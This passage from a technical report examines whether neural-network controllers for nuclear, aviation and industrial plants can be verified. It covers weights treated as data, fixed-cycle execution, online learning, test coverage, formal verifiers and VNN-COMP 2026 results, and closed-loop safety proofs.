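It is tempting to conclude that a network built entirely from verified operators needs no further verification. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each block computes its specified function for every permitted input.
2. The connections are correct, so every block receives data of the right shape and within its permitted range.
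3. The code generator and the compiler translate the diagram faithfully.
4. The program therefore computes the function that the diagram and the weights define.
5. That function meets the plant's safety requirements.
6. The controller therefore meets the plant's safety requirements.

Good engineering can support the statements about blocks, connections and translation, but engineers need the network's weights to check the connections. For example, to check whether a sum can overflow, they calculate its largest possible value from the weights and the range of the inputs. They have to repeat this calculation whenever they retrain the network. If the statements all hold, the program computes the intended formula.

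Nothing about the blocks supports the claim that this formula meets the safety requirements. The contract of a layer block says only that it computes Wx + b for whatever W and b it receives. Suppose that the valve controller uses layer blocks and that training has given the two weights on the temperature deviation the wrong sign:

h1 = max(0, −x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, −x1 − x2)

If the plant is too warm, with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, the sums are −0.3 and −0.7, and the valve stays shut. If the plant is too cool, with x1 = −0.5, the command is 1.0 and the valve opens. The blocks, the diagram and the machine code are the same as before, and every block still passes its tests.

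Conventional controllers have the same weakness. A PID block, the commonest controller in industry, calculates its command from the error e, the difference between the desired and the measured value:

u = Kp·e + Ki·(sum of e over time) + Kd·(rate of change of e)

Verifying a PID block does not verify the control loop that uses it, because an engineer still sets the gains Kp, Ki and Kd. A wrong sign on Kp can be as dangerous as a wrong sign in a learned controller's network. Plants therefore test the configured system instead of relying on the block's certificate.

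A PID block's contract specifies more about its behaviour than a neural-network block's contract does. Whatever its gains, a PID block outputs a weighted sum of the error, its integral and its derivative. A larger Kp makes the controller respond more strongly to the present error, and engineers can use control theory to choose the gains and check that the loop is stable. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, and the effect of each depends on the others and on which ReLUs are on. Depending on the weights, the same 13 blocks could steer an aircraft away from an intruder or towards it.

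The task force requires developers to verify that declared constants are correct, but reviewers cannot check a network's weights the way they normally check constants. A reviewer can look up a trip limit of 60 °C in the plant's safety analysis, whereas no document gives the right value for a weight of 0.0372 in the fourth layer. The reviewer can confirm that the weight matches the number training produced, which rules out a copying error but does not show whether the training went well. Evidence for that has to come from tests or from mathematical proofs about the whole network.

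### Are the weights data or software?

How much verification evidence can be reused depends partly on how engineers classify the weights. If weights are software, each new set is a new program that needs its own verification. If they are configuration data, loading them is like entering a trip limit or a gain, and much of the existing evidence might still apply.

Network weights can reasonably be called configuration. Platforms are designed to accept different settings, and Framatome lets plant staff change calibration factors and controller settings from a service unit, with key switches to control access. The task force recognises a class of simple devices, such as smart sensors, whose users can set parameters but cannot program them. Loading new weights likewise involves writing no instructions. If the new network has the same shape and the code has a single path, memory use is unchanged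 and a proven bound on execution time still holds. The 45 ACAS Xu networks could therefore share one timing analysis.

But the task force's definition of software covers ordinary settings as well as weights, so calling weights configuration would not exempt them from its rules. The comparison with a gain also fails in practice, because changing a gain adjusts a known behaviour, while replacing all the weights may replace the behaviour entirely. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, treats their text as data in the same sense, but verifying the interpreter does not verify a new program that it runs.

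DO-178C recognises parameter data items, which are files of values that influence what airborne software does without changing its machine code. Developers may verify such a file separately from the program only under certain conditions, which include being able to verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. This is routine for a table of fuel-tank dimensions, but for the 13,305 parameters of an ACAS Xu network it means verifying the collision-avoidance logic itself.

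## No interrupts, no custom code and no change during operation

The third restriction bans interrupts and custom code. It should also ban changes during operation, because the other bans are of little use if the program can change after engineers have examined it. A small feedforward network with frozen parameters can meet all these demands. Meeting them is harder for networks that are too slow for the control cycle and for models that learn while they run, and the software around any network can reintroduce custom code.

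### Events and polling

An event-driven program runs a piece of code whenever something happens. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Event-Driven Processor Programming* gives the example of a serial port that triggers an interrupt when it receives a character. Such a program reacts quickly, but its workload depends on outside events. If each message takes 1 millisecond to handle and 40 arrive within a 50-millisecond control cycle, only 10 milliseconds remain for the controller. Such bursts are more likely during an accident, when many alarms go off at once.

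A polling program reads every input at fixed times, whether or not anything has changed. According to *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026), most programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the standard computers of industrial automation, work this way. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026) gives typical cycle times of 1 to 100 milliseconds. At the start of each cycle, the PLC copies all its inputs into memory. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) explains that this copy does not change until the next cycle, so every part of the program works with the same measurements.

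American nuclear regulators also prefer fixed cycles. The NRC's *Guidance on Digital Computer Real-Time Performance* (2015), a draft for staff who review reactor designs, lists interrupts, multitasking, dynamic scheduling and event-driven design among the risky practices designers should avoid. Applicants who use them should describe how they control the risk.

Inference suits polling. Once the inputs are in memory, the program only has to multiply, add and apply the non-linear steps, without waiting for an outside event. If an accelerator does the arithmetic, however, the main processor must detect when it has finished. Usually the accelerator raises an interrupt, or the program keeps checking a flag.

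### What designers must show about sampling

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software expects designers who poll inputs to know how fast each quantity can change, and they choose the sampling interval to match. If a temperature can rise by at most 2 °C per second, it rises by at most 0.1 °C between readings 50 milliseconds apart. Vibrations need more care, because a pipe that vibrates 20 times per second is at the same point in its movement at every 50-millisecond reading, so it seems to be at rest.

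Designers need to know how long the signal from a sudden event lasts and how soon another event can follow. A program with a 50-millisecond cycle can miss a contact that closes for only 30 milliseconds, unless the hardware holds the signal until the next reading.

The task force also mentions periodic tasks in which each longer period is a multiple of the shorter ones. Tasks that run every 50 and every 100 milliseconds repeat their combined pattern every 100 milliseconds. With periods of 50 and 70 milliseconds, the pattern repeats only every 350 milliseconds, so there are more combinations to check.

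A learned controller also has to sample its inputs at the same interval as its training data. Suppose the valve controller's second input is the difference between successive temperature readings. If engineers train the network on readings 100 milliseconds apart and then run it every 50 milliseconds, the same steady rise in temperature produces differences half as large as in training. The network would underestimate the rise, even though every block works correctly.

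### A network that needs several cycles

A control program rarely uses the whole cycle, because a typical cycle, as the NRC describes it, also contains diagnostic and support software. Suppose these other tasks leave 20 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle for a network, and one inference takes 130 milliseconds. Engineers then have to split the inference into seven slices (130 / 20 = 6.5) and run one per cycle. The command is ready at the end of the seventh cycle, when the measurements it is based on are up to 7 × 50 = 350 milliseconds old.

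Slicing requires the program to keep extra data between cycles. The PLC replaces its frozen inputs every cycle, so the network needs its own copy. Otherwise, if a cut falls within the first layer, some units would use old measurements and others new ones. The program also has to store intermediate results and track which slice comes next. Its instructions now differ from cycle to cycle, but the same sequence repeats every seven cycles, whatever the measurements are. The slices have 140 milliseconds in total, which leaves 10 for saving and restoring data. If one layer alone takes 25 milliseconds, engineers have to cut inside that layer.

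Engineers could also run the network as a background task that the main control program interrupts every 50 milliseconds. They would not have to split the network up by hand, but this introduces the multitasking that the NRC considers risky. A separate processor for the network would be faster than either approach and could finish in 130 milliseconds, in time for the main program's cycle that starts at 150 milliseconds. Engineers would have to add the communication delay, because the NRC wants to see every computing and message delay between sensor and actuator.

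### What the delay does to the control loop

A late command corrects a deviation that may no longer exist. Suppose that a plant's deviation x stays constant unless the controller acts, and that a command reduces it by g times the measured deviation in every cycle. An ordinary controller reads its inputs at the start of a cycle and writes its command at the end, so each command takes effect one cycle after the measurement:

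x[k+1] = x[k] − g·x[k−1]

If g = 0.2, the initial deviation is 1 and no command is in force at the start, the deviation takes the values 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.44 and 0.32. It falls below a third of its initial size within 250 milliseconds.

With the sliced network, each command takes effect 350 milliseconds after the measurement and then stays in force for seven cycles, until the next one is ready. If n counts periods of 350 milliseconds, the deviation follows

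x[n+1] = x[n] − 7g·x[n−1]

The same g = 0.2 now gives 1, 1, −0.4, −1.8, −1.24, 1.28 and 3.02. The controller keeps pushing in the same direction after the deviation has changed sign, and the swings grow. A loop of this form is stable only if the factor in front of the last term is between 0 and 1. Slicing therefore lowers the limit on g from 1 to 1/7, or about 0.14. With g = 0.05 the loop is stable, but it takes 1,050 milliseconds to bring the deviation below a third of its starting value.

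The effect of this delay depends on the plant. A delay of 350 milliseconds should be harmless in a cooling tower whose temperature drifts over minutes, but it could make a drone crash. Engineers can include the delay in the training simulation so that the network learns to give gentler commands. But training cannot supply information about events that happen after the network has copied its inputs.

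This is worst for protection systems. If a fault occurs just after the network has copied its inputs, the next inference starts almost 350 milliseconds later and takes another 350, so the response can take nearly 700 milliseconds. The reactor in the earlier example must begin to shut down within 500 milliseconds, so it could not use this network even though every slice meets its own deadline.

### General frameworks and generated code

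The choice between a general machine-learning framework and a code generator such as Keras2C affects timing and determines how much unverified software a controller depends on.

| | General framework | Generated C code |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The program loads it from a file | The code and its constants describe one network |
| Memory | The program requests it at run time | The compiler reserves fixed buffers |
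| Operating system | Supplies files, memory and threads | Often unnecessary |
| Accelerator | The program calls the vendor's driver | Usually none |
| New weights | Engineers replace the file | Engineers generate and compile the code again |

The fixed buffers can be small because a feedforward network computes each layer from only the previous layer's results. The program can alternate between two buffers, each large enough for the widest layer. An ACAS Xu network needs two buffers of 50 numbers each, or 400 bytes in total, in addition to its 53 kilobytes of parameters.

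*A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (Urbann, Camphausen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early tool that turns a trained network into a single C function depending only on the standard mathematics library. The tool can replace loops with long lists of instructions and write each weight directly into the line that uses it. On small networks, the generated code ran between 1.4 and 11.8 times as fast as code from two established tools. The approach does not suit large networks. For MobileNetV2, an image network for mobile devices, it produced a 78-megabyte C file that still compiled but was too long for anyone to review by reading.

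Their generator also times several versions of each convolution and keeps the fastest, so two runs could choose different versions if the timings are close. For a safety system, engineers would want to fix this choice so that they can reproduce the program exactly.

Generated code exists for one application, so it could be called custom code, but it consists of a few patterns that the generator repeats, and engineers can qualify the generator once. The same argument supports the use of block diagrams in industrial controllers.

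PLC languages require static code. Structured Text, one of the IEC 61131-3 languages, allows neither dynamic memory nor recursion. *ICSML* (Doumanidis, Rajput and Maniatakos, 2022) presents a neural-network framework written in Structured Text. The framework supplies layers and activation functions as reusable parts and needs no support from the PLC's manufacturer. The paper tests it in a case study of a desalination plant, where the network monitors for signs of an attack but does not control the process.

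Speed is the main obstacle on PLCs. Doumanidis and colleagues list PLCs with 2 kilobytes to 16 gigabytes of memory. The Siemens S7-1200, a small model, has 150 kilobytes and takes about 2.3 microseconds per instruction. An ACAS Xu network would fit into its memory, but if each multiply-accumulate step took only two instructions, the network's 13,000 steps would take about 60 milliseconds. Even this network would therefore have to be sliced across more than one 50-millisecond cycle. The fastest S7-1500 takes 0.006 microseconds per instruction and would run the network in well under a millisecond.

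### Where custom code returns

Custom layers are the most direct way for unverified code to return, because someone has to write any step that the verified library lacks. Keras lets researchers wrap almost any expression in a "lambda" layer, but Structured Text cannot pass functions as arguments, so programmers cannot transfer these layers directly. *Reinforcement Learning Based Prediction of PID Controller Gains for Quadrotor UAVs* (2025) reports a similar problem with a drone's flight computer. The researchers designed their controller in Simulink, a block-diagram tool, and generated C++ code from it, but the code generator did not support the block that contained the learned part. Engineers have to modify or replace unsupported blocks and then show that the new version computes the same function. Designers can avoid the problem by limiting the network to the library's operators before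 training it.

Pre-processing is easier to overlook because researchers often write it as a few lines outside the model. Suppose the training program scales the valve controller's temperature T as (T − 30)/10, but the plant's software divides by 20. At 35 °C, x1 is then 0.25 instead of 0.5. The network receives plausible numbers and opens the valve too little.

Engineers can remove some of this code by moving it into the network. If a unit multiplies a scaled input by w and adds a bias b, then

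w·(T − m)/s + b = (w/s)·T + (b − w·m/s)

With w = 1, m = 30, s = 10 and b = 0, the new weight is 0.1 and the new bias is −3. At 35 °C the result is still 0.1 × 35 − 3 = 0.5, and the ordinary layer block does the scaling. Urbann and colleagues use the same method to merge a normalisation step into the preceding convolution. In fixed-point arithmetic, engineers must recheck the number format because the layer now receives raw temperatures and uses smaller weights.

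Accelerators bring in the most outside code. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes a learned controller for an experimental fusion device. Every millisecond, the controller receives three error values and sets the voltages of the magnetic coils. The researchers ran the network with TensorRT, NVIDIA's proprietary inference software. Inference took 0.056 milliseconds on average and at most 0.413, well within the one-millisecond cycle, but that maximum was measured and no proof rules out a slower run.

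The nuclear regulators' demands would be harder to meet than the deadline. Their task force requires developers to show, as far as reasonably practicable, that each major component, explicitly including libraries and drivers, has no remaining defects that could disable a safety function. Developers who cannot inspect a driver have to rely on tests, the supplier's evidence and operating experience. Experience with one version may be weak evidence for the next, and the rules on software changes also cover the components that the software depends on. For a small network, doing without the accelerator will usually be easier.

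### Learning while in service

In online learning, the controller keeps training during operation, adjusting its weights slightly after each new measurement. This can help if the plant changes, for example when a valve wears or a heat exchanger gets dirty. But engineers tested the program with its original weights, so after one update the controller is running a program they haven't tested.

Limiting the size of each update does not solve this problem. Suppose an update can change a weight of the valve controller by at most 0.001, and one update follows each 50-millisecond cycle. A weight could still move from 1 to −1 in 2,000 updates, or 100 seconds, without any single update looking alarming. If this happens to both weights on the temperature deviation, the valve stays shut when the plant is too warm, as in the earlier example with the wrong signs.

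Online learning is especially unsuitable for protection systems because they encounter almost no accidents. Months of training on normal operation could weaken the response to the rare events the system is meant to handle. Redundant controllers would also begin to behave differently, since each learns from slightly different sensor readings, and disagreement between them would no longer reliably indicate a fault.

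The task force's rules on changes are incompatible with unrestricted online learning. In safety systems, the program and its fixed data must be in read-only memory so that neither people nor software faults can change them during operation. The task force treats major and minor changes alike because even a small change can affect safety. Each change needs an analysis of its effects, tests on the installed computer, and an independent review, so a controller that learned in every 50-millisecond cycle would need all three 20 times per second.

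Engineers have several ways to limit what changes:

| Approach | What changes in service | What engineers have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen parameters | No parameters | One program |
| Scheduled re-release | No parameters between releases | Each new program before installation |
| Bounded adaptation | A few numbers within fixed limits | The program for all permitted values, and the effect of moving between them |
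| Unrestricted online learning | All weights | Every program that training could produce |

Fusion researchers already train controllers before operation. In *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), a learned controller trained offline in a simulator determines all the commands to its actuators every 50 milliseconds, within hard-coded limits that protect the machine. Such a controller can still respond to changing conditions with frozen parameters, as long as its inputs include measurements of those conditions.

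### Bounded adaptation and new releases

In bounded adaptation, the weights stay frozen and the program adjusts only a few numbers. For example, the valve controller could multiply its command by a factor p to compensate for wear:

u = p·(h1 + h2), with p between 0.8 and 1.2

For x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, the command then lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The factor can never reverse a command, because p is always positive. Engineers can analyse p as an additional input, but they also have to consider how it changes over time, since a loop that is stable for every constant value of p may become unstable when p varies. The integral in a PID block similarly changes during operation to correct a lasting error, and engineers usually limit its range.

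The drone controller mentioned above uses a learned model to choose the gains of a PID controller. If the model's weights are frozen and each gain has fixed limits, the controller can adjust to different flight conditions without learning in flight. These restrictions would narrow the range of possible commands, but engineers would still have to show that the drone remains stable with the combinations of gains the model chooses.

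Scheduled re-release is the better option when the whole network needs to change. Engineers collect data during operation, retrain the network offline, verify it, and install it while the plant is shut down. Nuclear plants already update calibration data as their fuel burns up. When staff load data electronically into a safety system, the task force requires a checksum, an automatic comparison with the original, and then a full test of the protection channel. Staff could load network weights the same way.

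These checks establish that the new weights arrived intact. If the code is unchanged, engineers can reuse the evidence on timing and memory, but they have to repeat the tests of behaviour for every new set of weights. Frequent releases would therefore be expensive, and it may be better to retrain only when monitoring shows that the old network is becoming inaccurate.

### Memory from one cycle to the next

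A controller with frozen parameters can still behave differently from one cycle to the next if it retains state. *Trace2ST* (2026) points out that ordinary PLC programs carry over timers and counters between cycles. Testers therefore have to control the whole sequence of inputs, the initial state and the passage of time, according to *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026). The nuclear regulators' rule to minimise retained state limits the testing effort.

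A recurrent network takes much more effort to test than a timer. A timer stores one number with a clear meaning, and a tester can set it to 4.9 seconds to see what happens just before a five-second limit. A recurrent layer with 50 units stores 50 numbers with no individual meaning. At 16 bits each, they allow 2^800 combinations, and nobody knows in advance which ones can occur. Fink and colleagues leave recurrent networks out of their review because they are significantly harder to verify.

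A single recurrent unit shows how long an old input can matter. Suppose that its stored value h changes in each cycle as follows:

h[t] = 0.9·h[t−1] + 0.1·x[t]

If a faulty sensor reports 10 for one cycle, h rises by 1. This error decays to 0.35 after ten more cycles and falls below 0.01 after 44. If the weight were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the error would grow every cycle. An invalid floating-point value never decays, because 0.9 times NaN is NaN. One invalid reading would disable the unit until the program resets it, so the program has to check each input before it reaches the network.

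Designers can often replace this memory with a window of past readings. If a feedforward network receives the last 20 values of each of its five inputs, its output depends only on those 100 numbers. The program still keeps state, but each stored number is a measurement that a tester can set directly, and a faulty reading disappears after 20 cycles. In an ACAS Xu-sized network, the first layer would grow from 250 to 5,000 weights, which would increase the total by about 37%, from 13,000 to 17,750. A recurrent network can use the same window if it starts from zero in every cycle and processes all 20 readings. This takes 20 times as many steps as updating it once per cycle, so a network that just meets its deadline with one update would have to run in slices.

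## Whether fixed execution makes behaviour verifiable

A small network with frozen parameters can meet all three restrictions, which makes its tests repeatable, but the program can still be hard to verify. In the valve controller, neither the single path nor complete test coverage reveals the fault.

### Full coverage with a fault

Structural coverage measures which statements or branches of a program the tests have executed. The valve controller has no branches, and any test executes all five of its instructions, so coverage reaches 100% after one test.

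The version with two if-statements needs only two tests for full branch coverage:

| x1 (temperature deviation) | x2 (rate of change) | ReLUs that are on | Valve command | Role in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Both | 2 | Covers one side of each branch |
| −1 | 0 | Neither | 0 | Covers the other side of each branch |
| 0 | −1 | Second only | 1 | Unnecessary for coverage |

The controller gives sensible commands in both required tests, opening the valve fully when the plant is much too warm and keeping it shut when the plant is much too cool. But when the temperature is normal and falling fast, it opens the valve halfway, which cools the plant further.

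At its highest level, DO-178C requires a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Each if-statement here has only one condition, so the same two tests satisfy this measure too. Coverage would also be complete if it counted units instead of lines, because the two tests switch every ReLU both on and off. Only testing every activation pattern would be certain to include the faulty case, and an ACAS Xu network may have billions of patterns.

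Even a test in the right place reveals nothing unless the tester knows what the answer should be. Suppose the engineers require the valve to stay shut when the plant is not too warm and its temperature is not rising:

if x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0, then u = 0

The controller breaks this rule whenever x2 < x1 ≤ 0, which holds for one eighth of all input combinations. Checking 35 random inputs against the rule would have a 99% chance of finding the fault. The written requirement is therefore more useful here than full coverage.

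### What a weight can be traced to

In a hand-written controller, a reviewer could trace this requirement to a line of code that shuts the valve under those two conditions. The network has no such line. The fault comes from the weight of −1 on x2 in the second hidden unit, which raises the command when the temperature falls. Setting that weight to zero cures it:

u = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1)

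Suppose a second requirement is that the command must never exceed 2.5, the most the valve's motor accepts. The original network's command never exceeds 2, but the repaired network's command reaches 3 when x1 and x2 are both 1. The same weight affects both requirements, so a reviewer cannot assign it to either, and the overlap is far worse in a network with 13,000 weights.

Tracing each line of the program back to a requirement is easy but uninformative, because every line is there to meet a requirement to compute the network. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, 2020) discusses the problem for aviation and concludes that requirements derived from a program's internal structure need another approach when the program is a neural network. One of its suggestions is to write requirements for the data set, such as which weather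 and corner cases it must include. Engineers can then link each requirement to training data, to tests on separate data and, where possible, to a mathematical property of the whole network. These links show how the engineers addressed a requirement, but only the tests and proofs show whether the network meets it.

### Proving a limit on the valve command

Formal verification can establish a property for every permitted input instead of a sample. Fink and colleagues use a general form for such properties. If X is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs, the verifier has to decide whether

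x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y

For the valve controller, let X contain all inputs between −1 and 1, and let Y contain all commands up to 2.5.

The simplest method follows ranges of values through the network. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each hidden unit outputs a value between 0 and 2, and their sum lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 2.5, because it allows x2 to be 1 in one unit and −1 in the other at the same time.

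Splitting the problem by activation pattern removes the slack:

| ReLUs that are on | Formula for u | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2·x1 | 2 |
| First only | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Second only | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The command always lies between 0 and 2, which proves the requirement. If the first ReLU is off, the command equals the second unit's output and cannot exceed 2, so a verifier can skip checking whether the second ReLU is on. Verifying large networks is feasible only because verifiers can skip most cases in this way.

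The same analysis finds the fault. If an engineer asks whether the valve can open when x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0, the verifier returns a counterexample such as (0, −1), and the engineer can run the program on that input to confirm that the valve opens.

### Why the general problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that this kind of question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but in the worst case, the time the known methods take to find them grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

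A test set in the main competition for network verifiers shows the reason directly. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe, it turns logic puzzles into networks with one hidden layer. The puzzles ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can check this clause:

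max(0, c − a − b)

One unit returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Other units reject inputs between 0 and 1. Finding an input that makes the whole network output success therefore requires solving the puzzle.

These networks can run along a single path with a fixed number of steps, but this does not make them easier to verify, because the difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Single-path execution therefore cannot make verification easy in general. This is a worst-case result, though, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

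### Three families of methods

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical search with arithmetic. It looks for a counterexample to the property, treating each ReLU as either on, with output equal to its input, or off, with output zero. After some choices, it checks whether the remaining linear equations and inequalities have a solution. If they have none, it records which choices conflict and tries others. If no combination works, the property holds. Reluplex, a solver of this kind, lets some ReLU equations fail temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

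Mixed-integer programming turns the same choices into an optimisation problem. Each ReLU gets a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For a hidden unit of the valve controller, with sum z and output h, the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2d, h ≤ z + 2(1 − d)

The conditions force h = z if d = 1 and h = 0 if d = 0. The solver then finds the largest possible u, which is 2. The constant 2 in the conditions comes from the range calculation, and tighter ranges usually make the search faster.

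Bound propagation avoids the choices at first by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For a sum z between −2 and 2, the output never lies above the line z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for both units gives

u ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

This is better than the 4 from simple ranges because x2 cancels, but it is still above 2.5. The verifier therefore splits the problem and calculates new bounds for each part, a method called branch and bound. It can split on a ReLU or on an input. Here it is enough to cut the range of x2 into four equal slices, because even the simple range calculation then gives at most 2.5 in every slice.

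Splitting inputs suits controllers with few measurements. Dividing each of five inputs into four slices makes 1,024 boxes, but a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and even two slices each would make 2^3,072 boxes, far too many to check. For images, verifiers mostly split ReLUs instead. Graphics processors can calculate bounds for many parts at once, and Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 work this way.

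### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to the ACAS Xu networks. One of the ten properties they tested requires that "clear of conflict" not have the best score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished, but the work showed that engineers could prove statements about a network of 300 ReLUs without testing every situation.

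VNN-COMP now uses these properties as a standard test, with 186 network-property pairs and a limit of 116 seconds for each. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, typically needed less than three seconds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. A year later, the competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 checks, of which α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94%.

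The table shows its results on a selection of benchmarks. "Inputs" counts only those that may vary.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proven | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
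| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 images | 138 million | up to 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A check counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample, so a high score doesn't mean that the networks are safe. In 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu checks, the network violates the property. A violation doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because the property may be stricter than safety requires or may not suit all 45 networks, so engineers would have to examine each case. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, most of whose weights are 1 or −1.

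A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 of the network's properties, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but contain more complicated non-linear steps. Difficulty seems to depend on how much of the network can change its behaviour within the range of inputs under study.

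Another benchmark supports this. It uses networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more units that can switch on or off, which makes their properties harder to prove. Engineers can presumably do the reverse and choose a controller's structure partly for ease of proof.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it may lose accuracy. One group trained image classifiers to withstand small changes to every pixel. At the larger of two permitted change sizes, its standard network classified 57% of the test images correctly, but the verifier could guarantee the right answer under every permitted change for only 35%. The trade-off is likely to be milder for a controller with five inputs, since ACAS Xu networks can be verified without special training.

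### How far to trust a verifier

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a claimed proof is harder to check, and verifiers have faults of their own. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, nnenum 58 and NeuralSAT 94. Agate, a new and unfinished tool, gave 955, partly because of a late fault in the code that writes out counterexamples.

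The true number of false proofs may be higher. Ladner and colleagues generally don't know the right answers in advance, so they can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and false proofs here would be hard to detect because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples.

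Some benchmarks address this by deliberately hiding counterexamples or by using puzzles with known answers. A stronger remedy would be for each tool to write out its proof, so that a small, separately verified program could check every step. The organisers name this as a long-term goal. It would also help with qualification, because engineers would need to trust only the checker and not the much larger verifier. This could matter for tools like Vibecheck, which placed second. An AI programming assistant wrote it over two months, and although it gave no wrong answers, nobody could offer the usual evidence of how its code was developed.

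### Real numbers and deployed arithmetic

Most verification methods treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but the controller uses rounded ones, so a property that has been proved can still fail when the program runs. This problem affected the rules of VNN-COMP. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample counts as a confirmed violation only if a fixed version of a standard program reproduces it without any tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdict repeatable but ties it to one implementation.

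If the requirement is looser than the bound proved in exact arithmetic, engineers can allow for rounding error with a margin. The proof shows that the valve command never exceeds 2 in exact arithmetic. If a separate analysis shows that rounding changes the command by at most 0.01, the deployed program never exceeds 2.01, which is well below 2.5. When the controller chooses among scores, as in ACAS Xu, the margin must cover the errors in both scores being compared. If each score can be off by ε, the verifier must show that the right advisory leads by more than 2ε.

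A margin for rounding does not cover overflow, which turned a command of 2.0 into −2.0 in the 8-bit valve controller, so engineers have to rule out overflow before relying on the margin.

The alternative is to analyse the program itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* lists general software verifiers, such as CBMC and ESBMC, that researchers have applied to networks, along with tools for networks whose weights are small integers. CBMC and ESBMC work on C code and can follow the computer's arithmetic bit by bit. They write out every iteration of every loop, which is straightforward only if the number of iterations has a known limit. The restrictions on execution do help here, because constant loops, fixed arrays and the absence of interrupts give these tools a finite program to analyse. But reasoning about thousands of multiplications bit by bit is much slower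 than reasoning about real numbers, so for networks the size of ACAS Xu, a proof over real numbers plus an error analysis is probably more practical.

### The controller and the plant together

A limit on the command does not show that the plant stays safe. A valve can obey every limit on its opening and still let the temperature pass 60 °C after 20 cycles. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the controller together with a model of the plant. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe one step of such a system as

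x[t+1] = x[t] + (F(x[t]) + B·u(x[t]) + ε)·δ

Here x is the state of the plant, F describes how that state changes by itself, u is the network, B gives the effect of the network's commands, ε is any disturbance within a stated range, and δ is the cycle length. The system is safe if, from every permitted starting state, it reaches a goal within a set number of cycles and never enters an unsafe state on the way.

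The difficulty is that small overestimates accumulate. Take a simple controller u = max(0, x) and a plant in which each command lowers the deviation by half its value:

x[t+1] = x[t] − 0.5·u(x[t])

If the deviation x starts between 0 and 1, it halves every cycle and is below 0.001 after ten. Suppose a verifier first calculates the range of the controller's output u, then passes that range to a separate analysis of the plant. Both x and u lie between 0 and 1, so the analysis gives a range of −0.5 to 1 for the next deviation, and −5 to 1 after ten cycles. It does not account for the fact that u is large only when x is large, so the verifier reports a danger that does not exist.

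Methods that keep this connection tend to be slow. One family of solvers writes the network and the plant as a single mixed-integer program, which is precise but cannot handle large networks. Another passes sets of states from one cycle to the next, which is faster but less precise. Akinwande and colleagues try to combine precision with speed. They copy the controller and the plant model once for every cycle, join the copies into one large network, and apply bound propagation and branch and bound to the whole. The verifier can then split either a ReLU or a range of plant states. With a controller the size of ACAS Xu, 20 cycles would require 6,000 ReLUs in the controller's copies alone. They report significant improvements over earlier tools but call scalability the central obstacle, because existing solvers cannot yet handle the networks and plants of real autonomous systems.

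These methods cover a limited number of cycles. To cover all future time, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, a function V that measures distance from the desired state and decreases every cycle. For the simple loop above, V = x² works because a positive deviation halves each cycle. A barrier function shows that the system never leaves a safe region. The condition on V involves only the present state and the next one, so a verifier for ordinary networks can check it. Fink and colleagues find this approach attractive for temperature control at CERN but note that constructing such functions for large networks is still a research problem.

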